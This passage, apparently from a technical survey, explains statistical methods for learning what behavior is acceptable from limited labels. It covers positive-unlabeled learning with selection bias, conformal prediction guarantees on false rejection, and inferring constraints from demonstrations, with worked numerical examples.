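The subtraction requires the labeled acceptable examples to have the same distribution as all acceptable behavior. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) calls this the standard assumption in the field. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, distinguish three ways in which a class can receive its labels:

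- *Completely at random.* Every acceptable behavior has the same chance of a label, so the propensity score *e*(*x*) is constant.
- *At random.* The chance depends on the measured features *x*, but on nothing else about whether the behavior is acceptable.
- *Not at random.* The chance also depends on how likely an identical behavior is to be acceptable, even after taking the features into account.

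If the labeled behaviors are chosen completely at random from the acceptable ones, the probability that a behavior has a label equals *c* times the probability that it is acceptable, where *c* is the fraction of acceptable behavior that is labeled. For instance, if reviewers have labeled 30% of acceptable behavior, a behavior with a 24% chance of having a label has an 80% chance of being acceptable.

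Selection bias breaks this relationship. Suppose the unlabeled behavior is 72% ordinary acceptable behavior, 8% acceptable behavior from an unusual group of users, and 20% violations, but reviewers have labeled only ordinary behavior. The unlabeled behavior that the labeled examples don't account for then includes all of the unusual group's behavior as well as the violations, so a classifier will reject both.

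An operator who knows that the true share is 80% can at least detect this problem. If the ordinary behavior lies in its own region, the subtraction there gives 0.72 − 0.80 = −0.08, which no distribution of violations could produce. The non-negative estimator would hide this warning if it set the whole negative bracket to zero.

If the propensity scores are known and above zero, weighting the labeled examples corrects the bias. A labeled example with *e*(*x*) = 0.25 represents four acceptable behaviors. The other three are in the unlabeled data, and the learner counts them as violations. Bekker and colleagues therefore give the labeled example a weight of 4 as acceptable and −3 as a violation. The negative weight cancels the three miscounted behaviors on average, and they prove that the resulting risk estimate is unbiased.

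The propensity scores are usually unknown. If they can vary freely, a behavior may lack a label either because it is unlikely to be acceptable or because reviewers seldom check behavior like it, and the data do not show which. Bekker and colleagues therefore assume that the propensity score depends on only some of the measurements, and alternate between estimating it and training the classifier. Underestimates are more harmful than overestimates. Halving the correct score produces twice as much bias as doubling it, in the opposite direction.

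### Adding the known violations

PU learning makes no use of known violations. Hsieh and colleagues combine them with the other two kinds of data by dividing the risk into three parts:

*R* = π E<sub>acceptable</sub>[*L*<sup>+</sup>] + ρ E<sub>known</sub>[*L*<sup>−</sup>] + (1 − π − ρ) E<sub>unseen</sub>[*L*<sup>−</sup>],

where E denotes an average and ρ is the share of use that consists of violations of the known kinds. If ρ is 5% in the running example, the unseen clusters make up 15% of use. The half-plane's overall error of 16.7% then consists of 1.8 percentage points from acceptable behavior, 0.1 from known violations and 14.8 from unseen ones.

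The labeled examples give direct estimates of the first two parts. The third requires unlabeled behavior and a two-step procedure:

1. Combine the acceptable examples and known violations into one class, and use non-negative PU learning to estimate σ(*x*), the probability that a behavior at *x* belongs to that class.
2. Train the final classifier on the three-part risk. Where the estimate of σ is at most a threshold η, unlabeled behaviors stand in for unseen violations, each with weight 1 − σ. Where it is above η, labeled examples stand in for them, with weight (1 − σ)/σ.

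In the running example, σ is about 0.005 at (0, 4), so an unlabeled behavior there counts almost fully as a violation. At the origin, σ is almost 1, so an unlabeled behavior there hardly counts as one at all. Unlabeled behavior could in theory supply the third part everywhere, but Hsieh and colleagues found that a flexible network eventually rejects any example that counts as a violation, however small its weight. The threshold keeps most acceptable behavior from being counted as a violation.

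Their error bound has two components. One shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* for each of the three samples, for common kinds of model. The other depends on the first step and does not shrink as the second step gets more data:

2*C*√(ζκ) + (2*C*/η)√((1 − ζ)κ).

Here κ is the mean squared error of the estimate of σ, ζ is the share of behavior where that estimate is at most η, and *C* is the largest possible loss. With *C* = 1, η = 0.5 and ζ = 0.2, this component is about 0.45 if the estimate is typically off by 0.1. The bound is therefore nearly useless unless the first step is very accurate. It also assumes that the two steps use separate data, but they did not in most of the experiments.

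The method assumes that π and ρ are known. An operator is unlikely to know ρ precisely, since it is the share of the known kinds in actual use rather than in incident reports. Estimating it raises the same problem as estimating π, because some unseen violations may resemble the known ones.

Hsieh and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 photographs. They treated four kinds of mammal as acceptable, and birds, frogs and four kinds of vehicle as violations. The table gives average error rates over ten trials. The standard PU method in the first column treats any known violations as representative. The method in the last column combines a PU classifier with one trained on the known violations, and accepts only what both accept.

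| Known violations | Standard PU method | Three-part risk | Two classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8% | 21.1% | – |
| Birds and frogs | 22.0% | 18.8% | 19.9% |
| Cars and trucks | 22.0% | 20.2% | 21.8% |

The error rates come from image networks of the late 2010s, so the differences between them are more informative than their absolute values. Known violations reduced the error even when they came from only two of the six classes. Labeled birds and frogs helped more than labeled cars and trucks, which Hsieh and colleagues attribute to the birds and frogs being more similar to mammals. This similarity makes them the hardest cases to classify without labels.

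Ye and colleagues found that known anomalies resembling normal data could reduce detection of other kinds. The results may differ partly because Hsieh and colleagues' unlabeled photographs included every class of violation, so training still penalized the classifier for accepting classes that had no labeled examples. But Hsieh and colleagues reported only the overall error, which could hide a higher error on one class.

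Without unlabeled behavior, the correction has much less information to use. Watanabe and Matsui (2022), in *Classification from Positive and Biased Negative Data with Skewed Labeled Posterior Probability*, estimate σ from the labeled data alone, which requires every violation to have some chance of being labeled. They also need a rough estimate of a good classifier's false rejection rate.

In one test, acceptable behavior followed a standard normal distribution in the plane, and violations came from clusters at (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 4) and (5, 5). An ordinary classifier was 96.1% accurate when the known violations came from the nearest cluster, but 87.1% when they came from the farthest. The corrected method stayed above 95%. But all four clusters lay in the same direction, so the correction only had to move the boundary closer to the acceptable examples. If the unseen clusters surrounded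 the acceptable examples, the straight boundary used in this test would miss some of them wherever it was placed.

### Learning from labeled violations and two logs

Some operators have labeled violations but no labeled acceptable behavior. Hammoudeh and Lowd give the example of spam and malware, where attackers change their methods quickly. Harmless messages and programs change much more slowly, but may be too varied for anyone to collect a representative labeled set. Their method uses an old log and a current log, both unlabeled, and assumes that acceptable behavior has the same distribution in both:

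1. Train a classifier on the labeled violations and the old log, to estimate the probability that each behavior in the old log is acceptable.
2. Weight each behavior in the old log by that probability, so that the weighted log resembles a sample of acceptable behavior. Train the final classifier on it and the current log.

Suppose the old log in the running example contains violations only around (4, 0), while the current log contains all four clusters. The first step gives almost no weight to the behaviors around (4, 0), which leaves nearly the standard normal distribution. In the second step, the three new clusters appear as an excess over that distribution. The method can work even if the new violations do not overlap with the labeled ones.

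However, the labeled violations still have to represent the violations in the old log. If that log already contained unrecorded violations around (0, 4), the first step would count them as acceptable, and the final classifier would tend to accept them. The method also requires the share of behavior in each log that is acceptable.

An operator who has representative acceptable examples does not need the old log or the labeled violations. Hammoudeh and Lowd cite a proof by Sakai and Shimizu that, when only the violations change, the problem reduces to ordinary PU learning on the acceptable examples and the current log. If both classes change arbitrarily, learning is impossible without more data or assumptions.

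### Unlabeled data from a different source

The unlabeled data may also come from a broader source than actual use. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) gives the example of genes that cause disease. The confirmed genes come from specialized studies, while the unlabeled genes may come from a list of all known genes.

Let *Q* be the true distribution of behavior in use, and let *B* be the distribution of the available unlabeled data. Lee and colleagues assume that *Q* is *smooth* relative to *B*, meaning that for every region *S*,

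*Q*(*S*) ≤ (1/*s*) · *B*(*S*)<sup>1/*q*</sup>,

for known constants *s* between 0 and 1 and *q* ≥ 1. The unlabeled data may contain irrelevant behavior but must not leave out anything that occurs in use. If half of the data comes from actual use and half is irrelevant, the condition holds with *s* = 1/2 and *q* = 1.

They prove that every candidate class with finite VC dimension *D* is then learnable from acceptable examples and unlabeled data, with a sample size of order

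(*D* + log(1/δ)) / (ε*s*)<sup>2*q*</sup>,

apart from logarithmic factors. For half-planes with ε = δ = 0.05, *s* = 1/2 and *q* = 1, this is about 10,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. With *q* = 2 it is about 15 million.

Ordinary error minimization, which treats the unlabeled data as violations and picks the candidate with the fewest mistakes, fails in this setting. Lee and colleagues give an example on a line, where the candidates are half-lines. The acceptable examples are spread evenly over [−1, 1] and the unlabeled data over [−2, 2]. Two situations produce exactly these data:

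- Behavior in use is spread over [−2, 1], and everything from −1 upward is acceptable.
- Behavior in use is spread over [−1, 2], and everything up to 1 is acceptable.

Any half-line the learner picks has an error of at least one third in one of the two situations. In both situations, the interval [−1, 1] correctly classifies all behavior that occurs, but it is not a half-line. The learner therefore has to be allowed to output sets outside the candidate class.

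Their algorithm finds such a set in rounds. In each round, it picks the candidate that contains nearly all the acceptable examples and the fewest unlabeled ones, then discards the unlabeled data outside that candidate. It outputs the intersection of all the candidates it picked. Here, it might pick everything from −1 upward in the first round and everything up to 1 in the second. The intersection of these is [−1, 1].

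This result gives good classification but does not recover the acceptable set. In both situations, *A* is an unbounded half-line and the output is bounded, so the output wrongly excludes acceptable points beyond one end. The error is still zero because no behavior in use falls there.

### Whether the unlabeled data contain the missing violations

All of these uses of unlabeled data assume that the data include the violations that will matter later. The smoothness condition fails for every *s* and *q* if a kind of violation occurs in use but has zero probability in the unlabeled data. This leaves the same gap in the log that a propensity score of zero leaves in the labels.

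A violation can be missing from the log because it is rare. If it makes up one in 100,000 behaviors, a log of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing it. One occurrence would not be enough, because the learner can detect only an excess over the expected number of acceptable behaviors. Suppose 0.1% of acceptable behavior falls in some region, and a kind of violation that makes up 0.05% of use also falls there. A log of 10,000 would have about 10 acceptable behaviors in the region, give or take 3, so 5 violations would be hard to detect. A log of a million would have about 1,000, give or take 32, so 500 violations would be easy to detect.

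A log can also lack certain violations because an existing filter blocked those requests before the system recorded them. A classifier trained on that log gets no examples of such requests to reject, so an operator who replaces the filter with the classifier could let them all through.

If the log contains no violations, it has the same distribution as the acceptable examples, and a classifier can separate the two no better than chance. Blanchard and colleagues therefore add a small proportion of uniform background points to the unlabeled data. These points determine the boundary when there are no violations, so the method returns a density level set, but any violations in the log outweigh them. The proportion has to shrink as the samples grow, but more slowly than the estimation error. For kinds of violation that are missing from the log, the learner again relies on an assumption about where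 violations occur.

A recent log is more likely to contain new violations, but it may also contain new acceptable behavior. If a product gains a feature and 5% of its use moves there, that use appears as an excess over the old acceptable examples, just as an attack would. Someone has to judge a sample of it to tell the two apart. A new kind of attack also appears in a log only after it has happened, which is too late if a single attack can do serious damage.

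## What conformal methods guarantee

An operator who cannot foresee the next kind of attack can still limit false rejections, because doing so requires only examples of acceptable behavior. *Conformal methods*, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, keep the false rejection rate at or below any level the operator chooses. They require the acceptable behavior in use to be exchangeable with the acceptable examples, but they need no candidate class and no assumption about the density of acceptable behavior.

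### The guarantee and its proof

Data are exchangeable if shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card affects which cards can follow. Payments from a year in which prices doubled are not exchangeable, because later payments tend to be larger.

A *nonconformity score* *s*(*x*) is a number that is higher for more unusual behavior, such as the distance from the average or the negative of an estimated density. The most common version of the method has four steps:

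1. Choose the score, using some of the acceptable examples and any other data.
2. Compute the scores *s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>n</sub> of *n* further acceptable examples, the *calibration set*.
3. For a new behavior *x*, compute the *conformal p-value*, *p*(*x*) = (1 + number of *i* with *s*<sub>i</sub> ≥ *s*(*x*)) / (*n* + 1).
4. Accept *x* if *p*(*x*) is greater than α, the tolerated rate of false rejection.

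*Coverage* is the probability that the learned set accepts a new acceptable behavior. The method guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α if the new behavior is exchangeable with the calibration set. When no two scores are equal, the new behavior's score is equally likely to have any of the *n* + 1 possible ranks. The method rejects the behavior only if its score is among the α(*n* + 1) highest, rounded down, which happens with probability at most α, and ties can only make rejection less likely.

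With 999 calibration examples and α = 5%, the method rejects a new behavior if its score is among the 50 highest of 1,000, so the false rejection rate is exactly 5%. The threshold is the 950th smallest calibration score, which the operator needs to compute only once. With 18 or fewer examples, the p-value is always above 5%, so the method accepts everything.

The proof works for any score, good or bad. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) also proves the converse, that any rule with this coverage for every exchangeable distribution is a conformal rule for some score. An operator who wants the guarantee can therefore choose only the score.

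### One calibration set, many cases

The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets, but an operator usually has only one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes how much the false rejection rate varies between sets. If the *n* calibration examples are independent and the scores continuous, the rate follows a Beta(*k*, *n* + 1 − *k*) distribution, where *k* is α(*n* + 1) rounded down and α is the 5% target. For 999 examples, the distribution is Beta(50, 950), with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. About nine calibration sets in ten give a rate between 3.9% and 6.2%. With 99 examples, the standard deviation is 2.2 points.

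Bates and colleagues also construct larger p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration examples and a share of 90%, one such adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046. The larger p-values miss some violations that the ordinary ones would detect.

Sharing one calibration set also makes the p-values of different cases depend on each other. If the set happens to contain few unusual examples, every new behavior looks more unusual than it should. The correlation between the p-values of two acceptable behaviors is only 1/(*n* + 2), or about 0.1% for 999 examples, but its effect accumulates over many cases.

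Fisher's combination test pools many p-values to decide whether a batch contains any violations. Bates and colleagues prove that if the batch is three times as large as the calibration set and both are large, the test with a nominal error rate of 5% raises a false alarm on 20.5% of batches with no violations. They derive a correction that restores the 5% error rate.

A fraud team may care more about the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flagged cases that are in fact acceptable. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits this rate by sorting the *m* p-values, finding the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest is at most *k*α/*m*, and flagging the *k* cases with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still limits the rate, on average over calibration sets, when the p-values are conformal and computed from a shared calibration set.

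The size of the calibration set still limits what the procedure can find. With 999 examples, no p-value can be below 0.001. In a batch of 10,000 cases with α = 5%, the procedure therefore flags either no cases or at least 200, so it would miss a single violation however extreme its score.

### What coverage leaves open

The proof of coverage makes no assumptions about violations, so the guarantee holds however the violations change, even if a new kind appears. However, it does not limit false acceptances, since even random scores give 95% coverage.

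In the running example, a learner that trains a classifier on the known violations around (4, 0) ranks behaviors by their first coordinate. Conformal calibration at 5% then gives approximately the half-plane *x*<sub>1</sub> ≤ 1.645. For a learner that scores behaviors by distance from the origin, the same calibration gives approximately the disk of radius 2.45. Both sets cover 95% of acceptable behavior.

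The half-plane catches 99% of the known kind of violation and the disk catches 96%, but the half-plane misses nearly all of the other kinds. If violations come equally from the four clusters, the half-plane catches 27% of them and the disk catches 96%. Testing on acceptable examples cannot reveal this difference, because both rules reject 5% of them, and testing on known violations would favor the half-plane.

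A rule can have exactly 95% coverage and still be useless. Le Bars and Humbert (2025) point out in *On Volume Minimization in Conformal Regression* that a rule can reach this coverage by accepting everything with probability 95% and nothing otherwise.

### Coverage for every group and context

Coverage is also an average over acceptable behavior, so a set with 95% coverage, like a 95% level set, can reject everything a small group of users does. An operator who knows the groups in advance can fix this by calibrating each one separately, which requires at least 19 examples per group for α = 5%.

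An operator might want a method that accepts 95% of acceptable behavior in every context, where a context could be the time and place of a payment. Tibshirani and colleagues derive a known impossibility result for contexts so fine-grained that no single one has positive probability. If a method meets this requirement for every distribution of independent data, and the space of behaviors has finite volume, then in each such context it accepts at least 95% of that volume on average, which by that measure is no better than the useless rule above.

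The calibration set almost surely contains no example from exactly the same context as a new case, so the data give no information about acceptable behavior in that context unless we assume that similar contexts have similar acceptable behavior.

### How small the set can be

Since coverage doesn't distinguish a good rule from a bad one, researchers also compare the volume of the accepted sets. Tibshirani and colleagues show that if the behavior space has finite volume, the average share of it that a rule accepts equals the rule's false acceptance rate for violations spread evenly over the space.

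For a known distribution with a positive density, the best score is provably 1 divided by the density. With randomization to handle the threshold exactly, this score gives the smallest average volume of any rule that has coverage for all exchangeable distributions, whatever the size of the calibration set. In the running example, it ranks behaviors by distance from the origin, so the accepted set is a disk. With 999 calibration examples, the disk's radius typically falls between 2.36 and 2.55.

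The density is unknown in practice, so *Efficient Nonparametric Conformal Prediction Regions* (Lei, Robins and Wasserman, 2011) uses a kernel density estimate as the score. The resulting conformal set is close to a plug-in density level set, and under the usual smoothness conditions it approaches the smallest set with the required coverage. If those conditions fail, the set may be much too large, but its coverage is still at least 1 − α, which an ordinary plug-in estimate does not guarantee.

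Conformal methods guarantee coverage for every distribution, but they cannot also guarantee a nearly minimal volume for every distribution. *Volume Optimality in Conformal Prediction with Structured Prediction Sets* (Gao, Shan and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is impossible even in one dimension. If a method has 95% coverage for every distribution, then for any higher coverage level below 100%, there is a distribution on which the method's average volume is at least that of the smallest set with the higher coverage.

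For example, suppose we divide the interval from 0 to 1 into a trillion equal cells, choose a billion of them at random, and let acceptable behavior be uniform on the chosen cells. A set with a total length of 0.00095 is enough to cover 95% of it. But 999 examples almost certainly all fall in different cells, so they look like a sample from the whole interval. A method that covers 95% when behavior is uniform on the whole interval must therefore return a set about a thousand times longer than necessary in this case.

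The solution is to compare the learned set only with sets of a simple form. Gao and colleagues use unions of at most *k* intervals. They find a union of nearly minimal length that contains enough of the training examples, build smaller unions inside it and larger ones around it, and score each point by how many of these sets contain it. They then calibrate as usual.

If the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, whatever it is, the learned set is with high probability no longer than the shortest union of *k* intervals with slightly higher coverage. The difference in coverage shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log *n*/*n*), where *n* is the number of examples. In the example with a trillion cells, the learned set is about 0.95 long, and no union of a few intervals with 95% coverage is much shorter. If the density has at most *k* peaks, the shortest union of *k* intervals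 is also the shortest set of any form with the same coverage.

*Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions* (Gao, Shan and colleagues, 2025), a second paper by the same group, extends the idea to many dimensions. It compares the learned set with the smallest ball that has slightly higher coverage. The algorithm returns an ellipsoid, which is bounded, and needs a number of examples proportional to *d*². The *d*-th root of the ellipsoid's volume is within a factor of about 1 + 1/√*d* of the same root for that ball. For balls, this root is proportional to the radius.

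Ignoring constants, that makes the radius 10% larger in 100 dimensions, which still multiplies the volume by nearly 14,000. Earlier algorithms had a factor of about 1 + 1/log *d*, which would multiply the volume by roughly 300 million. Gao and colleagues also prove that, unless P = NP, no algorithm that must return a ball can match their factor in a reasonable time on every distribution. As with the proper learners discussed earlier, requiring the output to have the same form as the target makes the problem harder. Even the best ball may be a poor detector, like the ball in 100 dimensions that catches only 29% of violations centered 4 units away.

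### Calibrating on violations

An operator who worries more about false acceptances can calibrate on known violations instead. With *m* known violations that played no part in choosing the score, the p-value of *x* as a violation is

*p*<sub>V</sub>(*x*) = (1 + number of known violations with a score of at most *s*(*x*)) / (*m* + 1).

The operator accepts *x* only if this p-value is at most β. If a new violation is exchangeable with the known ones, the rule accepts it with probability at most β, by the same argument about ranks.

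The smallest possible p-value is 1/(*m* + 1), so a bound of 0.1% takes at least 999 known violations. With exactly that many, the operator may accept only behavior that looks more acceptable than every one of them. In the running example, with the first coordinate as the score, the strictest possible rules are:

| Known violations | Bound on false acceptance | Typical rule: accept if *x*<sub>1</sub> is below | False rejection rate |
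|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.0% | 1.75 | 4% |
| 99 | 1.0% | 1.50 | 7% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.76 | 22% |

The bound is again an average over calibration sets. With 999 violations, there is a 5% chance that the true rate exceeds 0.3%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the operator would need about 3,000 violations.

None of these bounds applies to the other clusters. The strictest rule in the table accepts about 78% of the violations around (0, 4) and nearly all of those around (−4, 0). Adding more known violations of the same kind tightens the bound only for that kind.

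Repeated reports of the same failure also weaken the bound. Suppose 999 known violations come from 20 incidents. Violations within an incident resemble each other, so they are not exchangeable with a violation from a new incident. If the incidents are exchangeable, the operator can pick one violation from each. That leaves 20 examples, and the best available bound is 1/21, or 4.8%.

The two p-values are more informative together. If the first score is distance from the origin and the second is distance from (4, 0), a behavior at (−4, 0) has a very low p-value both as an acceptable behavior and as a known violation. It resembles neither group, so the operator can send it to a person instead of guessing.

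### Using labeled violations without relying on them

Ziyi Liang, Matteo Sesia and Wenguang Sun developed *integrative* conformal p-values, which use known violations to improve detection while keeping the limit on false rejections. Their method computes two preliminary p-values for each behavior: *u*<sub>0</sub>, which is low if the behavior is unusual among acceptable examples, and *u*<sub>1</sub>, which is low if it is unusual among known violations. A low ratio *u*<sub>0</sub>/*u*<sub>1</sub> suggests a violation.

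The method uses the ratio as a score, because the ratio is not itself a valid p-value. It counts how many acceptable calibration examples have a ratio at least as low as the new behavior's. The method also uses the calibration examples to calculate *u*<sub>0</sub>, which could break exchangeability. To prevent this, it includes the new behavior in the reference group for *u*<sub>0</sub>, so that all *n* + 1 behaviors are treated the same way.

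The validity of the final p-value depends only on the acceptable examples. The known violations can be few, biased or even mislabeled, and the false rejection rate stays at or below α. But their quality affects how many violations the method catches, and biased ones can make it worse than a method that ignores them.

In the running example, let the two scores be the distances from the origin and from (4, 0). With unlimited data, *u*<sub>0</sub> is exp(−‖*x*‖²/2), *u*<sub>1</sub> is exp(−‖*x* − (4, 0)‖²/2), and their ratio is exp(8 − 4*x*<sub>1</sub>). A two-class classifier learns this same density ratio, so the method returns the half-plane *x*<sub>1</sub> ≤ 1.645 and misses almost every violation around (−4, 0).

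With only 50 known violations, the distortion is much smaller. The p-value *u*<sub>1</sub> cannot fall below 1/51, so beyond a certain distance from (4, 0) it stops changing, and *u*<sub>0</sub> alone determines the ranking. With plenty of acceptable examples, the method still catches more than 90% of the violations around (−4, 0). It would gradually catch fewer of them if many more violations of the known kind were collected.

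### When acceptable behavior changes

Coverage can fail when acceptable behavior during deployment differs from the calibration set. In the running example, if the center of acceptable behavior moves from the origin to (1, 0), the disk of radius 2.45 rejects 13% of acceptable behavior instead of 5%.

A correction exists when only the mix of contexts changes, while acceptable behavior within each context stays the same. Let *w*(*x*) be the density of context *x* in use divided by its density in the calibration set. Each calibration example then counts with its weight *w*<sub>i</sub>, and the p-value of a behavior with score *s* in context *x* is

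(*w*(*x*) + sum of *w*<sub>i</sub> over examples with *s*<sub>i</sub> ≥ *s*) / (*w*(*x*) + sum of all *w*<sub>i</sub>).

Suppose half of the calibration payments happened at night, but three quarters of the payments the rule is used on do. Weighting night payments by 1.5 and daytime payments by 0.5 restores the coverage guarantee. Li (2026), in *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*, proves that 1 divided by the density of behavior in its context is still the best score. The weights change the threshold but not how the rule ranks behaviors.

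The weighted p-value is always at least the new case's share of the total weight. If that share exceeds 5%, a rule with α = 5% accepts every behavior in that context. With 999 calibration examples whose weights average 1, this happens when a context is more than about 53 times as common in use as in calibration.

Li proves that no rule valid for all weighted-exchangeable distributions can avoid the problem. If the space of behaviors has infinite volume and there is some chance of meeting a context that exceeds this limit, every such rule accepts a set of infinite average volume. When *w*(*x*) is unbounded, this holds for calibration sets of every finite size. The result depends on requiring validity for that whole class of distributions, which is larger than the class of independent draws under a shift in contexts. Li gives an example, without any shift, in which a rule valid only for independent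 draws accepts a smaller set.

These results also assume that the operator knows *w* exactly. Operators usually have to estimate it from data, and Li's guarantees do not cover the error in that estimate. The estimate is least reliable for contexts that are rare in the calibration set, which also have the largest weights.

An operator who has calibration data from several sources but does not know which will resemble future use can require coverage under each of them. A simple method is to compute a separate p-value for each source and accept a behavior if any p-value exceeds α. Coverage then holds for every source, and therefore for every mixture of them. If two groups of users have behavior that forms separate clusters, the accepted region is roughly two disks.

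*Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) characterizes the smallest set with this property. Its coverage is exactly 1 − α under at least one source, but it may be larger than necessary for the distribution that actually occurs. The guarantee covers only future distributions that are mixtures of the listed sources.

### Violations in the calibration set

Calibration sets may contain violations that nobody noticed. Suppose these violations make up a fraction ε of the distribution that the calibration examples are drawn from. The method rejects at most a fraction α of that mixture on average, so the false rejection rate is at most α/(1 − ε). With α = 5% and ε = 10%, this bound is 5.6%, so contamination does little harm to the guarantee itself.

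The larger effect is on false acceptances. Violations with high scores fill the top ranks of the calibration set and push the threshold outward. In the running example, suppose the score is still the distance from the origin but some calibration examples come from the violation clusters. With large calibration sets and α = 5%, the results are:

| Violations in the calibration set | False rejection rate | Violations caught |
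|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 96% |
| 5% | 0.8% | 85% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 50% |

An unexpectedly low false rejection rate on a clean sample is therefore a warning sign. But if the operator measures the rate on more data from the same contaminated source, it will be 5% in every row.

Removing suspicious examples by their score causes the opposite problem, too many false rejections. If the calibration set is clean but the operator discards the 5% of examples with the highest scores as a precaution, the remaining examples are no longer exchangeable with acceptable behavior in use, and the false rejection rate rises to 9.75%. To keep the guarantee, someone has to judge the examples by something other than their scores and remove only actual violations.

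## Constraints inferred from demonstrations

An acceptable example can also reveal violations if the person's goal is known. If a driver passes an empty side road and takes a longer route, the side road was probably off limits. *Inverse constraint learning* applies this reasoning to *demonstrations*, which are recorded sequences of states and actions from someone who respects constraints the learner cannot see. The learner starts with the demonstrator's goal, expressed as a reward to maximize or a cost to minimize, and infers the constraints.

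### Cheaper paths as implied violations

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, assume that the learner knows the cost function, how the system moves, and where each task starts and ends. If a demonstration is the cheapest acceptable way to do a task, every cheaper path that the system could have followed must break a hidden constraint. Their method works as follows:

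1. For each demonstration, sample cheaper paths with the same start and goal.
2. Divide the space into cells, and mark every cell on a demonstration as acceptable.
3. Require every cheaper path to contain at least one forbidden cell.
4. For each remaining cell, suppose that it is acceptable, and check whether any assignment of the other cells still meets these requirements. If none does, the cell must be forbidden.

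In one test, the forbidden region was a U shape on a 5 × 5 grid, which allows about 34 million possible forbidden sets. Four demonstrations alone narrowed these to 256, and considering paths more efficient than those demonstrated narrowed them to 3. The remaining sets differ only in two cells, at least one of which is forbidden. Further demonstrations could not distinguish the three sets, because no task on this grid has a more efficient path through only one of the two cells.

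*DEMONSTRATE* (2025), a method for controlling robots with language, still uses this step. It simulates random inputs and treats results with a lower cost-function value than the demonstration as violations.

### A grid with two forbidden cells

Suppose a robot moves up, down, left or right on this grid, and each step costs 1:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 4 | | forbidden | |
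| Row 3 | | | |
| Row 2 | start | forbidden | goal |
| Row 1 | | | |

The direct route through the middle cell of row 2 takes two steps, but the demonstrator takes a four-step route through row 1. The direct route is the only one shorter than four steps, so the middle cell of row 2 must be forbidden.

Any route through the forbidden cell in row 4 takes at least six steps. The demonstrator would avoid that cell whether or not it was forbidden, so the demonstration gives no information about it. The demonstration shows that five cells are acceptable and one is forbidden. It leaves six undetermined, so 64 forbidden sets remain possible, and repeating the demonstration would not reduce that number.

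A demonstration of a different task would reveal the forbidden cell in the middle of the top row, row 4. If the robot has to get from the top left corner to the top right, the direct route passes through that cell, so the demonstrator goes down to row 3, across and back up. This shows that the top middle cell is forbidden and that the five cells on the detour are acceptable, so the two demonstrations together determine the whole grid. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) has the learner request demonstrations with new starts and goals for this reason.

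Implied violations are therefore unrepresentative, because they occur only where breaking the constraint would have helped the demonstrator. Everywhere else, their propensity score is zero. This does little harm if the robot keeps doing the same task, since entering the undetermined cells wouldn't help it. But if the task changes, a learner that treats those cells as acceptable will drive through the top one.

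Large forbidden regions are also hard to learn completely. Chou and colleagues prove that if the system moves at most a distance Δ per step, the learner can be certain a point is forbidden only if it lies within Δ of the region's edge. In practice it often learns less. For example, when the demonstrator minimizes path length, no shortcut passes through just one forbidden point along a long straight wall, so the learner remains uncertain about the points there.

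The argument also depends on the demonstrator being close to optimal. If a demonstration's cost may exceed that of the best acceptable path by up to a fraction δ, only paths with less than 1/(1 + δ) of the demonstration's cost certainly break a constraint. The four-step detour still implies that the shorter path breaks a constraint if the detour's cost might be up to 50% above the optimum, but not if it might be up to 100% above.

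A learner with the wrong cost function can infer constraints that do not exist. If a driver avoids a road because it is bumpy, a learner that counts only distance will infer that the road is forbidden. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) extends the approach to cases where the learner is unsure of the cost function.

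### Demonstrators who make mistakes

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model a demonstrator who usually, but not always, prefers better paths. Under constraints *C*, a permitted path ξ with reward *R*(ξ) has probability

P(ξ) = e<sup>β*R*(ξ)</sup> / *Z*(*C*),

where β measures how consistently the demonstrator pursues reward, and *Z*(*C*) is the sum of e<sup>β*R*</sup> over all permitted paths. Suppose a new constraint removes a share *p* of the probability without removing any demonstrated path. The probability of every demonstration then rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *p*). The most likely constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without ruling out a demonstration.

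If the learner may choose any set of constraints, the best fit always comes from forbidding everything that no demonstrator did. The behavior that remains allowed is the closure of the examples when every set is a candidate. Scobee and Sastry avoid this result by adding simple constraints one at a time, choosing the most likely one at each step, and stopping when the fit improves by less than a threshold.

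In the grid above, with β = 1 and only the four routes that cross within a single row, an unconstrained demonstrator takes row 2 with probability 78%, rows 1 and 3 with probability 10.5% each, and row 4 with probability 1.4%. Forbidding the middle cell of row 2 makes each demonstration about 4.5 times as likely. If the demonstrations use both row 1 and row 3, also forbidding the middle cell of row 4 increases the likelihood of each by a further factor of only 1.07. This is an improvement of 0.065 on the method's logarithmic scale, below the threshold of 0.1 in Scobee and Sastry's experiments. With that threshold, the method would stop before finding the second constraint, however many demonstrations it had.

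With a lower threshold, the learner would find it eventually, because an imperfect demonstrator would sometimes cross in row 4 if that were allowed. With β = 1, 46 demonstrations would give a 95% chance of at least one such crossing. With β = 3, it would take about 2,400. More skilled demonstrators thus reveal less about places they have no reason to visit. But a low threshold increases the risk of inferring false constraints. If the learner has only a few demonstrations and they all happen to use row 1, it will conclude that row 3 is blocked.

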